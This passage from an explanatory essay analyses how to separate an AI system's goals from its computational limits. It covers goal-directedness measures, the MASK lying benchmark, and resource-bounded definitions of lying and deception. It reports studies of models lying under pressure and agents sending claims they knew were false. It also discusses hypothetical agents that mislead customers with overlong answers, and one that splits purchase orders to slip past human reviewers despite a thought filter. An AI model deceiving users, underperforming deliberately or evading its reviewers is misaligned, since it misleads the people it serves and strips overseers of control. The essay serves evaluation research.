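Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They argue that this measure favours the wrong explanations.

Any explanation determines the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows of the table need only that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length.

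The explanation in the fifth row is almost exactly as long as the one in the first, because it only adds a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent loves stars or hates them.

The remaining step is to show that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to include answers to disputed questions about what is rational.

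This step is weaker for simple artificial agents. The shortest description of the moves in the maze may well be "look three steps ahead and prefer orange". The sensible explanation would then be as short as its rivals, but a tie is not enough to identify the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals requires assumptions about what agents are likely to want, or how they plan, that don't come from observing behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. One possible assumption is that agents make good use of limited computation, so that many apparent biases are efficient shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply to humans, partly because it would treat our goals as roughly the same as evolution's. An evaluator of an AI system has the advantage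 of knowing exactly which machine it runs on, but the system's goal may differ from its training objective, just as our goals may differ from evolution's.

### Inferring the budget along with the goal

Jacob and colleagues assume that an agent uses a known search procedure and stops after an unknown number of steps, its budget. To infer the goal and budget together, they calculate how probable the observed moves would be under each possible goal and budget. They then choose the goal and range of budgets that make those moves most probable.

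Trying every budget would usually take a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already computed what an agent that looks 1, 2 or 19 steps ahead would do, so testing all the smaller budgets takes almost no extra computation.

The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which the better an option is, the more likely the agent is to choose it. Its formula is essentially the same as that of Ortega and colleagues' solution. The model depends only on how good the options are, so it predicts the same choice whether the orange star is easy or hard to find, and it can't explain why the agent switches to blue.

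One test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with a different reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The new method predicted 44% of their next moves exactly, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model in which every agent looked 20 steps ahead. It recovered these lookahead budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards. The method therefore identified the agents' limits better than their goals, even though the agents used exactly the search procedure in its model.

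The method also gave plausible results on human data. In 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours to a listener, it inferred that the weakest players described colours literally, while stronger players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the description. In chess, it inferred that players searched more deeply when they were stronger, faced stronger opponents or played slower games. But its predictions were barely more accurate than those of rival models (44.2% of chess moves against about 43.8%). The chess test also assumed that both players wanted to win, so it shows only that we can infer a budget when we already know the goal.

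The method excludes most of the explanations in the table, so we can again infer something about the agent's goals from its moves. An agent that searches for what it wants can't be doing the opposite of what a good planner would do. The agent's moves don't prove that it searches in this way, but the assumption is reasonable if we know something about how the agent works.

Knowing the budget also suggests an experiment. Jacob and colleagues point out that we could give the agent in the maze a hint, such as telling it to turn right at the start. The hint should change where the agent goes if it prefers orange but couldn't find the route, and make no difference if it prefers blue in that maze.

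### Two measures of goal-directedness

Evaluators often want to know how strongly a model pursues a particular goal, such as the task in its instructions. Two recent measures of this differ in how they treat inability.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is behavioural. They consider agents at every level of success, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does:

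- MEG is the average of log *m*(action) − log(1/*k*), added up over the agent's decisions, where *m*(action) is the probability that the best-predicting policy gives to the action taken, and *k* is the number of available actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this move an 80% chance, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

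Multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change MEG. It is always zero for a goal the agent can't affect. However, the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task can provide more evidence. MEG also gives the same score to a mouse that always avoids the cheese as to one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could fix this by making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

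A low MEG can mean that the mouse doesn't care about cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by measuring what the agent is capable of. Their definition is:

- GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀), where *R* is the agent's average reward, *R*₀ is the average reward for acting at random, and *R*_c is the best average reward available to an agent with the same relevant capabilities.

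A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, so that random movement earns 0 on average. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time earns 0.6 on average. If it can smell the cheese perfectly, it could have earned 1, so its score is 0.6. If a blocked nose lets it detect the right direction only 80% of the time, it could not have earned more than 0.6, so its score is 1.

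| Mouse | Goes towards the cheese | Could go towards it | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good nose, often careless | 80% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Blocked nose, always tries | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Good nose, usually avoids cheese | 20% | 100% | 0.19 | −0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues' measure is a resource-bounded definition of wanting. Its denominator is a quantity we can estimate by testing the agent, rather than the best program for a machine.

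### Building towers of blocks

To estimate capabilities, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the model that it could measure a block repeatedly to get a better estimate.

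In a separate test, they asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task, adding similar errors to the blocks' true heights and choosing the two that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is the height the model could achieve if it measured as carefully in the tower task as in the separate test.

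With five blocks, towers made of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and towers made of the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16 cm, and the simulation gives 17 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured the blocks less accurately might reach only 16 cm in the simulation, and would then score 1 for building the same towers.

The other tasks were to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances, and to do all this without being told the blocks' heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

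Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and carried on without doing so.

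Task performance did not predict these scores well. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so it got a lower score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property of a model. In a further test, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its towers, but they were still far from what the simulation predicted.

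These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but left them out because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model is equally careless on both, or deliberately does badly on the short ones, the evaluator will underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its effort. The method also gives each part of a task its own budget. A model that has a fixed number of tokens for the whole task may be right to measure each block less often, just as the mail sorter may be right to use a faster procedure. To rule this out, the evaluator should give the model a budget for the whole task as large as the total it used on the parts.

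A model may also score low because it has other goals. For example, its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times. GD measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal it was given.

### Wrong goals and wrong maps

An agent can also fail because it has false beliefs about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by adding probes to a behavioural test. They gave an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a square grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes.

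The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but adding objects that looked like goals did affect the model's moves. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys lead to progress.

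A linear probe trained to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations got 39% of the squares right on 11 × 11 grids, and a probe with one hidden layer got 76%. The better probe usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it often missed walls.

Arghal and colleagues next checked each wrong move against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. The figure ranged from 37% in mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal.

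This is plausible, but one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map, so some wrong moves would fit the recovered map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better (87% on average) than they fitted the recovered map (83%), so the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses this map to make its choices. When Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal was elsewhere, its choices changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once and at particular tokens. Replacing the activations that the probes had read, one layer at a time, had no effect. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, the map hasn't yet been shown to be a belief.

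### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They aim several of their examples at MEG:

- **No cheese.** A mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy does equally well, so searching is indistinguishable from wandering.
- **The stone.** A stone can't move, so its random behaviour and its best behaviour are the same.
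- **The black hole.** A mouse "collects" a black hole that will pull it in whichever way it goes.

MEG gives a score of zero in such cases if we model the agent as unable to affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so MEG counts every behaviour as equally goal-directed. They accept that measuring capabilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory handle these cases, including the stone and the black hole.

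GD is undefined when an agent's actual, random and best possible rewards are all equal, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens with the stone, the mouse near the black hole and the mouse without cheese. An undefined score is better than zero because it shows the evaluator that the test can't reveal whether the agent has the goal. No other test could reveal this for the stone, but the evaluator can add cheese for the mouse that had none and test it again.

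Accounting for an agent's capabilities doesn't settle how specifically to describe its goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop it feeling hungry. All three goals lead to the same behaviour in a grid with one piece of cheese, and the mouse needs the same capabilities for each, so all three get the same score. An evaluator can distinguish the third goal from the other two by swapping the cheese for bread, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

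Looking inside the system doesn't remove this problem. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to detect from a model's activations whether the model had been rewarded in training for only a few outcomes or for many. They treat rewarding only a few outcomes as a source of goal-directed behaviour. Even if that is right, the classifier can't identify which goal a model has.

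In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice can see each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or can't smell the cheese. Testing the first mouse alone would show how well it detects smells, but interpreting a bluff also requires a model of what each mouse expects the other to do. Neither measure includes such a model, which limits how far we can apply them to AI agents that deal with people or other agents.

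These objections show that a score depends on how the evaluator describes the goal, the options and the agent's limits. But the score isn't arbitrary, because once the evaluator has stated the goal and the budget, there is a fact about whether the agent could have done better, though it may be hard to establish.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to give a system the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its answers around that average:

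- error = bias² + variance
- error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models each write a program many times, and each fails an average of 20% of the program's five tests. The first model always fails the same test, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second has a 20% chance of failing each test on each attempt. Its average score on a test is 0.8, which is 0.2 below a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Variance therefore makes up 0.16 of its total error of 0.20, so its incoherence is 80%.

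Hägele and colleagues usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software problems and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions need longer reasoning, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. When the researchers split a model's answers to a question at the median reasoning length, the longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

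In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

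They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it is more likely to behave unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited to tasks with clear right answers and, in their view, training objectives that matched what the developers intended. They warn that where the training objective is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

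If a model gives a different wrong answer each time, it probably isn't using those answers to pursue some other stable goal. Averaging the answers reduces this variance without changing the model's goals. If variance makes up 80% of the error, averaging 16 independent answers reduces its share of the remaining error to 20%. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

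Bias is much weaker evidence of a wrong goal, because inability can also cause consistent errors. The agent in the maze that looks three steps ahead will miss the same orange star every time, so all its error is bias, even though it prefers orange. Taking more samples at the same budget will only repeat the result, so it is more informative to let the agent look ten steps ahead. If it then walks to the orange star, its earlier choice was due to its limits. If it still chooses blue, it may prefer blue in that maze, or the route to the orange star may take eleven steps.

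## When is a false statement a lie rather than a failure to work something out?

A false answer, like a failed task, can result from a system's goals or from its failure to work something out. A model that says 1591 is prime may have the goal of making the hearer believe it, or may have stopped checking divisors too early. We usually separate lies from mistakes by asking what the speaker believed, but this is hard to establish for an AI system.

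### Lying and deceiving

The philosopher James Mahon gives the traditional definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008):

- **Lying** is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it.
- **Deceiving** is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

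A speaker can lie without deceiving anyone, because deception requires the attempt to succeed. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that the comrade is with his cousins. By coincidence, the captors find the comrade in the cemetery. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive them about where the comrade was.

People can also deceive without lying. Suppose a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter.

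Both definitions require the speaker to believe that something is false, and some philosophers find this too strict. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition counts this as deception, because it requires only that Michael doesn't believe the bridge is safe. An AI system may often be in Michael's position, since it can give a confident answer without having worked out whether it is true.

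### Definitions made for AI systems

Several definitions of AI deception don't depend on what a system believes. In *AI Deception*, for example, Park and colleagues test for regular patterns of false beliefs in users. They argue that this test applies even if a model only plays roles, because a model can learn to play deceptive ones.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, says a system has a minimal capacity for deception if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs, and does so because those beliefs help it achieve its goals. Dung counts something as a goal if it helps explain or predict what the system does.

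Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* defines deception only by a statement's effect on the hearer. A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move the hearer away from the belief she would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This definition already includes a budget for thinking, but for the hearer rather than the speaker.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* sets three conditions for deception. The hearer's action must actually or potentially benefit the system. The action must be reasonable for a hearer of limited rationality who holds a particular belief. That belief must differ from the system's own, so an evaluator still has to find out what the system believes.

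Ward and colleagues (2023) replace belief with acceptance. An agent accepts a claim when it acts as if it had observed that the claim was true. For example, a delivery robot accepts that a bridge is closed if it takes the same detour as it would after seeing the barrier. We can test this without looking inside the robot, as long as it has no other reason to take the detour.

Philosophers also use "accept" in a weaker sense. On Andreas Stokke's view, to assert something is to propose that everyone accept it for the purposes of the conversation, even if nobody believes it. On this view, a student who denies plagiarism to a dean who knows she is guilty is lying, though she has no hope of convincing him. The dean may leave her denial unchallenged during the conversation and still fail her afterwards, so he doesn't accept it in Ward and colleagues' sense. Below, "accept" has Ward and colleagues'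 sense.

### Deception and error

Thormann argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that behavioural definitions confuse deception with error. In his example, Mary thinks on a Monday that it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. When her friend John makes fun of her, she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it too. Mary made a mistake, but she meets both Tarsney's and Dung's conditions for deception. She moved John away from the belief he would have held with better information, and his false belief served her goal of not being laughed at.

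Language models can make similar mistakes. Suppose a model has picked up the false belief from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum post, which convinces the user. If the model's goal is to please users, it has caused a false belief that serves its goal, but it said what it took to be true. Park and colleagues list a similar case as deception. In their case, models repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis.

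Thormann acknowledges that neither Dung nor Tarsney was offering a complete definition of deception, and that Dung agrees that beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have beliefs. The 2025 survey tries to exclude errors differently. It treats a false statement as deception if the system makes it more often when doing so benefits the system, repeats it reliably in similar situations, and thereby changes what hearers do. A model that believes the emoji exists could pass all three tests if its training had rewarded confident answers, so the survey still needs its condition about the system's own belief.

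Thormann defines strategic deception using simpler versions of belief and desire, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. Their function is to produce behaviour that would bring about the desired outcome if the belief were true. They must also combine flexibly, so that a change in either can change what the system does. A thermostat has both, because its behaviour depends on the temperature it measures and the temperature someone has set. An opossum that plays dead whenever it sees a predator gives no evidence of either. A system deceives strategically if it gives a hearer a false belief that the system g-believes to be false, and does so because it g-desires that the hearer have this belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it.

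This definition separates Mary's mistake from a lie, but Thormann admits that researchers haven't yet shown that the patterns in models' activations that track truth play the role of g-beliefs. The definition also doesn't mention computation. The seahorse model might treat the emoji as real when it answers at once, but conclude that there is no such emoji after a page of reasoning. Whether its quick answer is an error or a lie then depends on how much reasoning we count.

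### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the traditional definition of lying into a test with 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a claim that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. **Pressure.** The tester puts the model in a situation where a false statement would help, such as drafting a press statement, and records what it says.
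2. **Belief.** The tester asks the same model about the claim three times without pressure, and adds two indirect questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. **Comparison.** A second language model identifies the value that each answer commits the model to, and a program compares these values.

Ren and colleagues count a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. A model that wrongly puts the poverty rate at 4%, both when asked neutrally and under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction, because a speaker with mistaken beliefs can be honest without being truthful. Ren and colleagues don't check whether the model intends to mislead anyone, but they design the situations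 to give it an incentive to do so.

Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

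Later honesty scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for the model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by altering the model's activations as it generated text.

Newer models may score better on MASK than older ones partly because nobody looked for the prompts that would make them lie. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped to build MASK, contributors wrote the pressure prompts to work against particular models from 2024.

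MASK can also miss lies, because it checks only one claim in each example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same answer. When another model read the full transcripts, it frequently found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this problem is less serious when comparing models than when deciding whether a particular answer is a lie.

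### The budget behind an elicited belief

Ren and colleagues define a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. Their definition doesn't limit how much working the model may do first, although this can change whether a false statement counts as a lie. Suppose we add the claim that 1591 is prime to the benchmark, and a model asserts it under pressure. The assertion is a lie if the model, when not under pressure, does enough working to consistently answer that 1591 is 37 × 43. It isn't a lie if the model does no working and consistently answers that 1591 is prime.

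| Working allowed on the neutral questions | The model's neutral answers | Verdict on "1591 is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sometimes "prime", sometimes "not prime" | No belief, so no lie |
| None | "Prime" every time | Honest but inaccurate |
| A hundred tokens | "Not prime" every time | A lie |

Most of MASK's claims need recall rather than arithmetic, but the problem remains because models can recall some facts only after thinking, as Calderon and colleagues found. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) treats the examples that state the relevant facts in the model's instructions as an exception. For these, MASK doesn't elicit a belief and assumes the model believes what it has just read. That assumption is reasonable for a fact the instructions state directly, but not for one that follows from them only after a long calculation.

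Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by MASK's definition, so a larger model has more opportunities to lie. This may explain part of the negative correlation between training computation and honesty. MASK also has a normalised score that counts only the examples where the tester could identify a belief, which is fairer to models that know more.

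How much a model reasons before making a statement under pressure also matters. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant a loss, such as missing out on a raise by giving a teammate credit for an analysis. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after writing 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation. In general, the longer they deliberated, the more often they chose the honest option.

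The models don't seem to have needed the extra time to find better arguments. Another model that read the reasoning correctly predicted about 97% of honest choices but only 53% of deceptive ones, no better than guessing. Deceptive choices were also more likely to change when Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma. They suggest that honest answers are more stable, so longer reasoning tends to end in one. The choices were recommendations about what to do, not statements of fact, but they show that extra tokens can change a model's honesty without changing what it can work out.

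A test for lying should give the model the same token budget when checking what it believes as when eliciting the statement being tested. If a tester allows a thousand tokens for a neutral question but only ten when the model is under pressure, a contradiction between the answers may only mean that the model had too few tokens to work out the second one.

### A resource-bounded definition of lying

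A resource-bounded definition of lying depends on what the speaker could compute instead of what it believed. Its first condition is that the speaker asserts a claim *p* to a hearer. Silence is not normally an assertion, so it is not normally a lie.

The speaker must also be able to compute, from its information and within a budget *b*, that *p* is false. The budget must cover finding a method as well as running it. This condition excludes Mary, unless she remembers something that would give her the right day, such as yesterday being Sunday. It also excludes Sartre's prisoner, because nobody can correctly compute that a true claim is false. We could include him by asking instead whether his information counted against the claim, but an evaluator who starts from a false statement doesn't need this change.

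Finally, the speaker must aim at the hearer's accepting *p*. An actor who speaks a false line on stage has no such aim.

These conditions still count some honest mistakes as lies. Suppose an accountant adds up a column wrongly and reports the total to a client. She could have found the slip in a minute, and she wants the client to accept her figure, but only because she thinks it is right. We therefore have to require that the speaker's aim would survive the computation. The full definition is:

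- A speaker lies, relative to a budget *b*, if it asserts *p*, can compute within *b* that *p* is false, and aims at the hearer's accepting *p*, and would still have this aim if it had done the computation.

An evaluator can test the last condition by giving the model the result. For example, if a model has told a judge that 1591 is prime, the evaluator can put the factors 37 and 43 in its private notes, keep the incentive the same and ask again. The first answer was probably an innocent mistake if the model now corrects itself, and probably not if it repeats the claim.

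As in the example of 1591, the budget can be either the computation the speaker did or all the computation available to it. The first, smaller budget gives a definition of lying close to the traditional one.

We can define deception without requiring the speaker to assert *p*. The speaker's behaviour only has to lead the hearer to accept *p*. In the table, we apply all three kinds of definition to four difficult cases.

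| Case | Behavioural | Ideal | Resource-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsehood too costly to detect | Deceptive if such claims regularly mislead people and serve another end | A lie | Not a lie |
| A check the speaker avoids | The same | A lie | A lie if the budget covers the check and the speaker would have made the claim anyway |
| A true answer too long to unpack | Deceptive if such answers regularly mislead people and serve another end | Not deceptive, if the hearer is a perfect reasoner too | Not a lie, but deceptive if the speaker can work out that the hearer will run out of time and relies on it |
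| Many innocent steps | Deceptive if the pattern is regular and serves another end | Deceptive | Not a lie, and deceptive only if the speaker can work out the effect and would still go ahead |

### A falsehood too costly to detect

A model tells a judge that the smaller prime factor of a 270-digit number ends in 7, to get the judge to pay for the answer. The factor actually ends in 3. The model has ten thousand tokens and no tools, and finding the factors would take many GPU-years.

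An agent may make a false statement because it lacks the resources to work out the truth, as when it can do too few divisions to factor 1591. Such a statement is a lie under an ideal definition but not under the resource-bounded one. The resource-bounded definition seems right here if lying requires more than being wrong.

One could still argue that it was a lie, because the model had no grounds for the claim either. A large prime can end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the model should have given its answer a probability of only about 25%. Some philosophers hold that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no idea whether it is true.

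We can accept much of this reply without changing the definition. A speaker who states an answer flatly suggests that they have worked it out. If the model also says that it factored the number when it did not, it can discover that this second claim is false by checking its own working. The claim about the factor is a guess, but the claim about the calculation is a lie even if the model has very little compute. If the model only implies that it did the calculation, it may deceive without lying. An evaluator should therefore check how a model reached its answer and how confident it is, as well as whether the answer is true.

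### A check the speaker avoids

A customer asks a sales agent whether a forty-page contract contains a cancellation fee. The contract has one on page 31. The agent has the contract and enough tokens to read it several times, but it answers "no" without opening the file.

The agent didn't lie if we count only the computation it did, but it lied if we count all the computation available to it, provided that it would have given the same answer after reading page 31. The larger budget is better here, because otherwise a system could keep its false statements from counting as lies by choosing to compute nothing. The operators should set the budget to the amount of computation they made available for the task.

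Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that this confuses lying with carelessness. The agent never believed there was a fee, and a speaker with limited time can't check most of what it says. The requirement that the agent keep the same aim after doing the computation partly answers this objection, because a merely careless agent would correct itself after reading the contract.

Under the same requirement, some agents that we might want to blame also don't count as lying. Suppose the agent would tell the truth if it knew about the fee, and leaves the file closed for that reason. It doesn't lie about the fee under the resource-bounded definition, even with the larger budget. But it isn't honest either, which is consistent with the case *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) makes that honesty takes more than an absence of insincerity. An evaluator could look for such avoidance by comparing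 how often the agent opens contracts when a fee would lose the sale with how often it opens them when a fee would help.

Some agents work out that a claim is false and then argue themselves out of that conclusion. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents on tasks in which honesty conflicted with confidentiality and getting the job done. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged that a claim was false and sent it anyway. Eighteen of them argued the doubt away before sending it, and 12 of those 18 ended up treating the claim as true. Those 12 weren't lying if we look only at what they held true when they sent the message. But they had already worked out that the claim was false, so the resource-bounded definition can count their messages as lies if the budget covers the whole chain of thought.

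In a variant of the experiment, adding a paragraph about honesty to the agents' instructions made little difference. With the paragraph, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it.

### A true answer too long to unpack

A customer has five minutes to decide whether to buy an insurance policy and asks an AI agent whether it covers floods. The agent sends sixty pages of accurate definitions and exclusions, which together imply that floods aren't covered. The customer skims them, concludes that the policy covers floods, and buys it. The agent had worked out that customers who receive the long answer usually buy.

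Nobody lied to the customer, because every sentence was true. A perfect reasoner would have drawn the right conclusion at once, so the ideal definition does not count this as deception if it is applied to the hearer as well as the speaker. The customer's mistake depends on how much reasoning she can do. Tarsney's definition handles this well, because she would have rejected her conclusion with enough time to think. The 2025 survey's definition also handles it well, because it only requires her purchase to be reasonable for a hearer of limited rationality.

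Here, the resource-bounded definition of deception depends on both the agent's budget and the customer's. The agent can work out within its own budget that the customer will not reach the right answer within hers, and it relies on this to make the sale.

The agent could have given a shorter true answer, "no". Its best defence is that it withheld nothing. If we blame speakers whenever a hearer runs out of time, almost any full answer to a hard question could count as deceptive, since it will leave somebody with a false impression. But the length of an answer is part of the deception when the speaker can easily find a short answer that would correct the hearer's mistake, and chooses a long one because it won't correct it. A long answer isn't evidence of bad faith if the question has no short one.

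### Many innocent steps

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent has a filter that stops any thought about misleading the people who review its orders. The agent notices that orders above £1,000 take a week longer. It can't think about avoiding the reviewers who cause the delay, so it treats the delay as a scheduling problem involving order sizes and waiting times. The best schedule splits a £9,000 order into ten orders of £900. The reviewers, who see only orders above £1,000, conclude that the agent has made no large purchases.

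Noticing a delay, restating a problem and minimising waiting time are useful skills unrelated to deception, but together they produced a false impression that the agent never represented. *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* calls this kind of failure deep deceptiveness. It argues that deception is a property of the agent and its environment together, so to detect it we may have to predict how a complicated environment will respond. The schedule in this example would not mislead the reviewers if they saw every order.

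Under a behavioural definition, the agent deceives its reviewers if it does this regularly, because their false impression gets its orders through faster. Under an ideal definition, it also deceives them, because a perfect reasoner would have seen why the schedule worked. Under Thormann's definition, it does not deceive them, because it has no g-desire about what they believe.

Under the resource-bounded definition, whether an agent deceives depends on what the whole agent can compute, not on whether some part of it already represents the falsehood. A comment on *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* raises a similar possibility, that intentions belong to a model as a whole rather than to any one circuit. The agent deceives the reviewers if it could work out within its budget that they were mistaken and would still split the order after doing so. If the filter prevents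 it from ever reaching that conclusion, it doesn't deceive them, regardless of how large the purchases are.

A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that this gets the priorities wrong, because the company loses control of its spending either way. Tarsney argues that a system with such powers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The filter makes matters worse, since it lets the agent evade review while passing any test for deceptive thoughts.

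One commenter on *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* objects that the important question is whether an AI tries to deceive, which we can study in simple environments. But a purchasing agent that passed such a test could still mislead its reviewers once it encountered the £1,000 rule. This reply is convincing as a point about risk, so an evaluator who wants to prevent harm should measure what the reviewers come to believe, regardless of what the agent has worked out. The resource-bounded definition answers the separate question of whether explaining the effect to the agent would be enough to make it stop.

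## Can an evaluator establish what a system with more computing power knows?

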